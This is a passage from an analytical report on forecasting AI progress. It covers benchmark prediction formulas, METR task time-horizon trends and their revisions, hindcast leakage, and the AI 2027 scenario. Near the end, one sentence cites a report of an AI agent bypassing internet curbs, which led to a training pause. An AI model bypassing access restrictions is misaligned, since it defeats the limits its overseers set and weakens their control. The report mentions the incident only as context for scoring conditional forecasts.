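In another test they withheld the top tenth of models on two agent benchmarks (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one, GPT-4 alone on the other). The formulas, fitted to much weaker models, closely predicted the withheld models' scores. However, the prediction for GPT-4 was ex post, because it used GPT-4's own results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

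Splitting the models by size also differs from splitting them by date, because formulas fitted to newer models can be tested on older ones. Qwen1.5-4B, a small model from 2024 that took 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, was used to fit the formulas, while BLOOM, a large model from 2022 that took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, was in the test group. The test therefore shows whether a pattern in small models continues in large ones, but not what anyone could have predicted in 2022.

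Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them on new models. By 1 September they had collected 20 such models, including the largest version of Llama 3.1. They judged the predictions accurate on tasks where performance jumps suddenly. On a set of school mathematics problems, they called the forecast for plain prompting "a bit off", though still better than one based on computation.

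This registration fixed only the equations, so the forecasts were conditional, like the retailer's equation for television prices in the first section. When Llama 3.1 appeared, the researchers had to test it on the common benchmarks and enter the results into the equations. Researchers can use such a formula to avoid running an expensive agent test on an existing model, but they cannot use it to predict when AI will reach a given score without separately forecasting results on the common benchmarks.

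The registered test removed one kind of leakage, because Ruan and colleagues could not adjust their formulas to models that did not yet exist. The withheld models, by contrast, had influenced the method, because the team chose to use three summary numbers partly on the grounds that three gave the best results in most of their experiments. They also varied the cut-off in the original data so that the test group ranged from 60 to 5 per cent of the models. On the sudden-jump tasks, their method had much lower overall errors than forecasts based on computation in seven of eight set-ups, so a single lucky split is unlikely to explain the result.

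### One scale for many benchmarks

Individual benchmarks often last only a year or two before the best models approach full marks. Ho and colleagues therefore joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

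The formula does not include dates or computation. After fitting it, Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through the capabilities of record-setting models over time. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Extending the line to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4, which they converted to a METR task time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) of about 17 weeks.

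The forecast is ex ante because its only input is the date. Ho and colleagues also ran a hindcast from September 2024, which slightly underestimated progress over the following year. A strict hindcast would have to rebuild the whole scale using only scores available in September 2024. Otherwise, later models' results affect the estimated difficulty of each benchmark, and therefore the estimated capability of earlier models.

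About a year of results now allows a rough check of the forecast. Epoch AI uses the same approach in its regularly updated Capabilities Index, but on a different numerical scale. Its page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1 at 142.3, and GPT-5 has a score of 150. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 implies that one of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 23 index points. Converting their o1 score at that rate gives 141.5, close to the published index value.

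In September 2026, Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* gave that model a score of 167. The table shows the scores that different growth rates would have implied for its release date, starting from GPT-5's score in August 2025.

| Data used for the trend | Units per year | Implied index score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All models since 2019 | 0.42 | 160 |
| Models since 2023 (the main forecast) | 0.55 | 164 |
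| Models since April 2024 | 0.69 | 167 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 167 |

By this measure, the main forecast was too low by about three months of progress. The exact match in the third row is partly luck, since one model's score is noisy and Epoch AI revises the index as new results arrive. In another September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That equals about 0.61 units a year, within the interval Ho and colleagues gave.

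In 2025 a forecaster would have had little reason to prefer the steepest line. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, but this fell just short of their threshold of 2. Their procedure also produced false alarms an average of 38 per cent of the time in simulated data with no acceleration. As with the estimation windows that Rossi and Inoue studied, the choice of starting year changed the forecast, and the best choice became clear only later.

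### Withholding harder questions and whole benchmarks

Two studies from 2026 test whether existing benchmarks can predict performance on other material. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) addresses the problem that a benchmark no longer separates models once they all answer correctly. The researchers kept only questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. They used how newer models solved these questions to predict those models' performance on harder ones.

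The best method had a language model compare two records of correct solutions and judge which came from the more capable system. In a test on 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26 on the study's capability scale, less than a fifth of the baseline's.

That baseline was easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models, although models had been improving rapidly. A trend line like Ho and colleagues' would have been harder to beat. The method is also ex post, because the judge needs solutions from the new model. The researchers repeated the test in mathematics and science for five half-years each, from early 2024 onwards, and the judges did not beat the baseline in four of the ten cases.

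In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks. Four were "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid professional work. Zhu withheld each of these four in turn and predicted the missing results from the other eleven benchmarks, summarised either as one general score or as three scores.

Three scores predicted the economic benchmarks slightly better than one, reducing mean squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. Three scores did better with linear methods, but one score did better with methods based on decision trees. Zhu had fixed his hypotheses and thresholds in advance, but not which of these methods would decide the result.

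The study has no forecast origin, so it tests prediction across benchmarks, not across time. Zhu's formulas also used the economic benchmark's scores for four-fifths of the configurations to predict the remaining fifth. Some configurations are the same model with different settings, so the prediction for one could draw on the known result for another. Zhu notes that withholding all four economic benchmarks together would have been a sharper test.

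His data help explain why forecasts based on the date alone do so well for leading models. Release date by itself accounted for about half of the variation in the main general score. A method that predicts one benchmark from others may therefore succeed largely because newer models do better on all of them. A tester has to compare it with a forecast from the date to find out whether it captures anything more specific.

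### Choosing benchmarks that showed progress

Researchers prefer benchmarks on which models have begun to make progress but have not yet reached the maximum score. Ho and colleagues drew on a collection that favours widely used, unsaturated benchmarks. When Ruan and colleagues added newer benchmarks to their study, they left out two on which open models had not yet made meaningful progress.

These choices are reasonable, since a row of scores near zero contains little information. But they can make progress look more predictable than it was, as Farmer and Lafond's selection of improving technologies probably did. If researchers stop using a benchmark because its scores have stalled, later hindcasts will leave it out.

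Developers can also train models with particular benchmarks in mind or publish only their best results. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had reported scores with benchmarks of similar age on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equal to a little over two months of progress at the average rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result is not clear evidence of either practice.

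### Cut-offs around the first reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Its release date matters for interpreting almost every test discussed here. Ruan and colleagues stopped collecting models for their registered test on 1 September 2024, just before o1 appeared. Their formulas passed the test, but the models tested were built much like those used to fit the formulas.

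Ho and colleagues deliberately started their hindcast at the worst moment, since every model that set a new record in the following year was a reasoning model. The forecast was too low. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports a similar failure. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, even though the judges could see those models' solutions. The error therefore came from a change in how solutions relate to capability, which is the kind of change Hendry and Mizon warned about.

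Someone who designs a hindcast in 2026 knows all this and can choose whether to test a method on the change. With an origin in early 2024 and a horizon of six months, the forecast ends before the change. If the origin is in late 2025, the data used to fit the method already include reasoning models. Reporting the error from every possible origin would remove most of this freedom, but it would not add evidence about such breaks, because the record since 2023 contains only one of this size.

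### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have also asked language models to do the forecasting. Paleka and colleagues describe several kinds of leakage in hindcasts of this sort.

If a test uses only questions that have already been resolved, a model can use the test date to infer some of the answers. For example, a question written in 2021 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test, the answer must be "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed yet. Similarly, if a question about whether AI will reach some score by 2030 has already been resolved in 2026, the answer is almost certainly "yes".

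Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10 per cent in another, revealed their answers in this way. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different weakness, because journalists report what happened more often than what did not. In one such set, simple classifiers could answer more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

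Search tools are another source of leakage. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using newer data. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became internationally known only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

A model may also have been trained on information from after its developer's stated cut-off. GPT-4o, whose official cut-off was October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting that November between the US and Chinese presidents. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the meeting's exact date. This does not prove leakage, because newspapers in October had already discussed a possible meeting and the model could have guessed. Developers state a cut-off to warn users about outdated answers,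 and it does not guarantee that the model was trained on nothing later.

A language model with no information about an outcome may still have had access to other people's forecasts of it. Since May 2023, for example, users of the prediction site Manifold have bet on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and have explained their reasons. A model that matches such a crowd's accuracy may have copied its forecast. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring whether it can improve on it.

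They also recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the test date, and only events that happened after the model's release. A forecast made in advance is still more reliable, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time the outcome is known.

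## The task time horizon trend and AI 2027, 2025 to 2026

The benchmarks in the previous section stop measuring progress once the best models approach full marks. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to avoid this by measuring the tasks models can complete by how long they take people. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the length of software task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. If the trend continued to the end of the decade, AI would be able to carry out month-long projects on its own.

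### From test results to a doubling time

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between a second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks, it used researchers' estimates of the length instead. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times.

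For each model, METR fitted an S-curve to the results:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same function as in the previous section, t is the task's length, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The task time horizon is h, the length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. With natural logarithms, the formula equals 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 would have an 80 per cent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 per cent chance on a four-hour one. METR also reports the length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time, which is typically between a sixth and a quarter of h.

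METR then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h against each model's release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. The slope corresponds to a doubling every 207 days (95 per cent interval 166 to 240). As with Moore's law, the only input is the date, so ex ante and ex post forecasts are identical.

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for reaching it is mid-2029. Their introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but the 80 per cent interval in their summary ends in mid-2030.

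The date depends much more on the slope of the trend than on the horizons. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by about two years. Kwa and colleagues started from o1's 39-minute horizon and calculated that halving it would delay the date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

### A test that ran backwards

Kwa and colleagues fitted the line to all the frontier models they had measured, and reported no hindcast with the latest models withheld.

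They did test the trend on earlier models. Their early work covered only models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons doubled about every six months, but with so few models the error bars were very wide. They then wrote 66 tasks short enough to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and checked whether the recent trend, extended backwards, matched the results. When they added two models from 2025, the recent trend had a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 for the whole period, a difference within the margin of error.

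This is a reasonably clean backcast in Armstrong's sense, because METR's staff wrote the short tasks before seeing how any AI model performed on them. But the test was lenient, because the two doubling times imply growth that differs by a factor of about 2.8 over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The test also could not show whether the trend would continue.

METR's figures allow a crude hindcast. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon rose from 2 seconds to 5.4 minutes, doubling every 203 days. Extending that rate to February 2025 gives 62 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR measured 56. Because the hindcast uses only two points, however, it depends heavily on GPT-2's horizon. A horizon of 0.5 seconds would give a forecast of 120 minutes, and 3 seconds would give 51, although one of the paper's main authors later wrote in a note for METR that this range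 hardly matters to the long-run slope. METR also built the task suite years after the forecast origin, so nobody could have made this forecast in 2023.

### The extrapolation against later models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes in February 2025. The table extends this figure using three doubling times from Kwa and colleagues' paper: 207 days for the whole period, 143 days for models released in 2024, and about three months for the 2024 models when the very short tasks are left out. All values are in minutes, and the measurements are from 2026.

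| Model | Released | 207 days | 143 days | Three months | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 104 | 133 | 209 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 225 | 480 | 320 (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 191 | 321 | 837 | 719 |

The main forecast was too low for all three models, by a factor of about 2 for the first two and 3.8 for the third. It was still more accurate than a "no change" forecast of 60 minutes. The three forecasts overlap, so their errors are not independent. Even with the shortest doubling time in METR's interval, 166 days, the forecast for Opus 4.6 would have been only 254 minutes. That interval reflects uncertainty about the past trend, not the possibility that the trend would change.

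The figure of 207 days also relies on a small amount of later data, because Kwa and colleagues' current version includes o3, which OpenAI released a month after the first announcement. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the earlier value as 212 days. Using that value would lower the forecasts to 146 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 186 minutes for Opus 4.6, so the later data has little effect here.

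### Choosing between published rates

With a doubling time of three months, the forecasts for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 were close, but METR did not present this rate as its forecast. Kwa and colleagues reported low confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on seven frontier models, and wrote that an extrapolation based on so few "would not be robust". Anyone who now credits METR with the three-month forecast is choosing the rate after seeing the outcome.

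METR had nevertheless published reasons to expect faster growth. In its announcement, it said that recent models might predict future progress better than the long-run trend, and that fitting the trend to 2024 and 2025 alone would move the forecast date for month-long tasks about 2.5 years earlier. Thomas Kwa and colleagues also found that o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006). Kwa wrote in an online discussion that the two resulting dates for month-long tasks, 2027 and 2029 to 2030, roughly bracketed the team's uncertainty. He and his colleagues did not say how much weight to give each date, so the dates cannot be scored as a probability forecast.

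The announcement also gave a broader range of one to four doublings a year. Growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 works out at 3.8 doublings a year, just inside that range. But the range covers anything from a 2-fold to a 16-fold increase in the horizon each year, so the success is weak evidence of METR's ability to forecast.

The choice of rate affects risk assessments. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used extrapolated capability trends to put an upper bound on the risk from further development. For an upper bound, the faster of two plausible rates is safer, even if the slower one is more likely.

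*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, treated the faster pace as current but predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of computing budgets. Nobody can check this yet, because METR's tasks are too easy to measure later models.

### The January 2026 revision

METR replaced its task suite in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228, and measured 14 models again. The table shows some of the old and new horizons in minutes, with 95 per cent intervals.

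| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Time horizon estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites do not measure exactly the same quantity.

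Some verdicts on the forecasts depend on which version of the task suite is used, a problem economists also face when a statistical office revises its figures. GPT-5's horizon was 2.5 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on the original suite, which fits a doubling time of 143 days fairly well, and 3.6 times on the new one, which fits a doubling time of three months. Opus 4.5's horizon relative to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed, from 5.2 times to 5.3.

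The crude hindcast from 2023 does worse. With GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes instead of 5.4, it gives 32 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half the new measured value of 60. The method therefore fails on the second data vintage after passing on the first, although no new models were added to the test.

The doubling time for the whole period from 2019 was 196 days on the original suite and the same when METR combined the new values with old ones for the earliest models. This does not vindicate the seven-month forecast, because a line through nearly seven years of data changes little when the last year is unusual, and anyone using a forecast made in early 2025 needed to know about that last year. In the METR note, one of the main authors stands by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, but also reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which is a doubling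 every three and a half months.

The 89-day rate should not be used to score the 2025 extrapolation either. METR estimated it using models that included GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so their results are not an out-of-sample test of that rate.

### How firm is the twelve-hour figure?

METR revised its results again on 3 March 2026, this time to fix a modelling mistake. The fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every S-curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50 per cent horizon for strong models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix reduced recent values by up to 20 per cent. The 320-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 predates the fix, so the corrected value could be as low as 256 minutes, still well above the main forecast of 150.

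After the fix, the estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR then tried other reasonable choices, because the estimate for a model near the limit of the task suite is especially sensitive to them. The table gives some of the results and the doubling time each implies if the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays at 60 minutes.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Implied doubling time |
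|---|---|---|
| Published value | 11 h 59 min | 97 days |
| Perfect scores on all tasks under 15 minutes | About 9 h | 109 days |
| One slope β for all models | About 8 h 20 min | 113 days |
| Allowance for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 118 days |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days |
| Private tasks, allowance for errors, and a small failure rate on easy tasks | 5 h 9 min | 146 days |

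The second row shows that a more reliable model can appear to have a shorter horizon. When METR counted short tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed as successes, the model's measured horizon fell by a quarter. Under the standard formula, a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve keeps the predicted success rate above 50 per cent at longer task lengths.

The "private tasks" row concerns possible leakage, because about 15 per cent of the tasks are public and a developer could have trained a model on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the research engineering tasks that account for most of the gap. METR suspects that the model is good at that kind of task and that the suite has too few tasks to average this out.

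METR also tested the rival curves on withheld data. For each model, it left out one family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The curve with a single slope shared by all models predicted best. Because the test withheld tasks rather than later models, it shows which curve describes a model well but not whether the trend over time will hold. That curve gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon nearer eight hours than twelve.

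The 207-day doubling time gives a forecast of a little over three hours, which is too low under all of these choices. Even the lowest value in the table implies much faster growth. The choices do affect which faster rate fits best, since the last row fits a doubling time of 143 days and the first fits one of three months.

### Objections to the trend itself

*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method almost guarantees a straight line on a logarithmic scale, because once METR assumes an S-curve, a new model that solves one more task will continue the trend, and because METR mainly adds models that it expects to advance the frontier. It is right that much can depend on a few long tasks. But the S-curve does not determine how many tasks the next model solves or when it appears, so horizons would have stopped growing if models had stopped improving in 2025.

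Another critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, accepts that the trend is visible over several years but objects that the measurements are too noisy for shorter periods. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared 15 months apart and clearly differed in ability, yet the intervals around their time horizons overlap. Kwa and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that all the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every horizon together. Comparisons between models are therefore more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

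The estimates of task length are a more serious weakness, because an error that grows with length would change the slope of the trend. METR found an example when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of about 70 days. The benchmark's annotators had greatly underestimated how long outsiders needed for the easiest problems. METR estimated 3.9 minutes for that group, but its own contractors took 33 minutes on average. This made the older models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

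The same could happen with the longest tasks in METR's own suite. Of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more in January 2026, METR had timed people on only five. If the estimates for the other 26 are too long, recent growth is exaggerated. When METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, recent horizons fell by only 10 to 15 per cent, so large overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths cannot explain most of the acceleration.

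### The ceiling near 16 hours

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the new suite as "nearly saturated". On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A lower bound can be evidence against forecasts that fall below it. By that date, the 207-day trend had reached 4.3 hours and the 143-day trend 8.4 hours. The three-month trend had reached 28 hours, but the bound is not enough to determine whether that forecast was more accurate than one of 20 or 200 hours. METR also does not measure every important model. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as lacking time horizons, so a gap in the record is not evidence of a slowdown.

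This suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so it cannot be used to score the main forecast, for a horizon of 167 hours, or Ho and colleagues' forecast of 17 weeks by October 2028. METR will need new tasks to test either one, and the January revision showed that new tasks can change the trend.

If the time horizon went back to doubling every 207 days, starting from the published value for Opus 4.6, it would reach one month in about April 2028, slightly before the earliest date in METR's range. If it doubled every 89 days, it would reach one month in January 2027.

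### A curve that levels off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a different curve to METR's data:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is a ceiling that the horizon approaches but never exceeds. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling, and then slows. Ge and colleagues estimated that this point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR had rejected such curves because, as with benchmark scores, forecasts from the early part of the curve are too sensitive to small changes in the data.

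The curve's mean squared error on METR's horizons was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the curve because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR minimised them in logarithms. In minutes, a 50% error on GPT-5's original horizon adds about 650 times as much squared error as a 50% error on GPT-4's, so the last few models determine the curve almost entirely. The curve also has one more parameter than the exponential, which helps it fit those models.

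Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, in which a language model's basic ability and its reasoning ability each follow an S-curve and are multiplied together. By their estimate, basic ability levelled off after November 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its inflection point in June 2026. If they are right, the long exponential trend was a succession of separate advances and will end unless researchers find another. The argument is plausible, but the horizons up to 2025 do not show whether another advance will come.

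They concede that they evaluated all their estimates in-sample, and say METR's study did the same. They recommend checking the competing curves against new data, which is now partly possible. The latest model in their data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. The best measured horizons around their inflection date were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the ceiling of the simple curve must be roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, released five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a measured horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, but the lower end of its interval was 110 minutes, so that result alone was not decisive. Opus 4.6 then reached about twelve hours, and even the lowest alternative estimate, 5 hours 9 minutes, is well above 200 minutes.

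The second model is harder to reject because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then levels off. Opus 4.6 had exceeded both projections by February, so neither forecast the level well. But the projections differ in direction only after METR's measurements became unreliable. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, found that the data don't establish which trajectory the trend is following.

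### AI 2027 and shrinking doubling times

*AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. Its timeline work drew on METR's trend but assumed that growth would accelerate. In a discussion of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling might take 10 per cent less time than the one before. He said that some calculations he and Lifland had made gave 2028 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task as well as human professionals.

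If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, n doublings take

D(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months

If r is below 1, the total never exceeds D/(1 − r), however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The table starts from a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 and a first doubling that takes exactly seven months.

| Each doubling takes | Forecast for Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Month-long tasks | Infinite horizon |
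|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 146 minutes | June 2029 | Never |
| 10% less time | 148 minutes | April 2028 | December 2030 |
| 20% less time | 151 minutes | July 2027 | January 2028 |

After nine months the three forecasts differ by about 3 per cent, far less than the error in any measured horizon, but their dates for month-long tasks differ by almost two years. A hindcast over a short period therefore could not have shown which forecast was most accurate. The fast growth of 2025 does not show this either, because it exceeded all three forecasts, and a constant doubling time of about three months would explain it as well as a shrinking one would.

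Kwa gave this as the reason the paper contained no such forecast. He accepted much of the argument for acceleration but saw no way to choose between 10 and 20 per cent without relying heavily on prior belief. The later METR note makes the same criticism of the timelines model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Varying one parameter, which sets how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. Few data exist to estimate that parameter, so the forecast reflects its makers' judgement more than METR's measurements.

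Kokotajlo's main reason for expecting acceleration was conceptual. He argued that an AI able to reliably do tasks that take professionals ten years would hardly need several more doublings to do tasks that take 160 years, because at some point it would have all the necessary skills. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that AGI would technically have an infinite time horizon.

One reply was that skills may improve gradually, with no final missing piece. Another was that METR's definition of task length counts only successful human attempts. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but that does not mean a professional can do it in seven years. Kokotajlo conceded that if a horizon only measures which tasks an AI can do, not whether it matches people, it could in principle grow smoothly forever. He became less confident in the conceptual argument, but still thought that going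 from one year to ten years might be easier than from one hour to ten hours.

*AI 2027* also predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, according to a commenter in the forum thread *tdko's shortform*. The best score was about 64 per cent when the scenario appeared and about 75 per cent when the commenter wrote, so roughly half the predicted gain had occurred. This is one reader's tally rather than a full grading, and a miss on one benchmark is weak evidence about the rest of the scenario.

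The thread also contains a forecast that is easy to score against the wrong measure. The commenter read a superexponential line as reaching four hours at the end of 2025, and described that as eight times GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5's horizon was then already over two hours at 50 per cent success, so the line must refer to a stricter measure, probably 80 per cent success. METR's first figure for Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent, therefore does not confirm the forecast. At 80 per cent, even Opus 4.6, in February 2026, reached only about 70 minutes.

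### Timelines that assume no pause

Some later timelines are conditional on developers advancing as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is sensible for estimating what the technology allows without also predicting company policy or regulation. But it makes the forecast hard to score if developers hold back, as they did in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a delay to its largest planned training run. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports a further pause, announced in September, covering the company's most capable models.

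A scorer could try to subtract the lost time, which would change little for a single short pause. In two weeks the horizon grows by 5 per cent if it doubles every 207 days, and by 12 per cent if it doubles every 89. METR's March correction lowered some recent values by more than either amount. For an open-ended pause, or one that affects only some developers or some kinds of training, the scorer would have to estimate how far the company would have got without it, which is a forecast that nobody can check.

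Withheld models are another difficulty, because METR places each model on its trend by the date of its public announcement. If a company trains a more capable model and decides not to release it, the public trend slows even though what is technically feasible has not changed. Reuters reported such a decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The condition also lets the forecaster claim success if the predicted capability arrives on time despite the pauses, and reply that the condition was not met if it does not. To prevent this, forecasters would have to state in advance which pauses void the forecast and how they will adjust the date for shorter ones. They would also have to publish an unconditional date alongside the conditional one.
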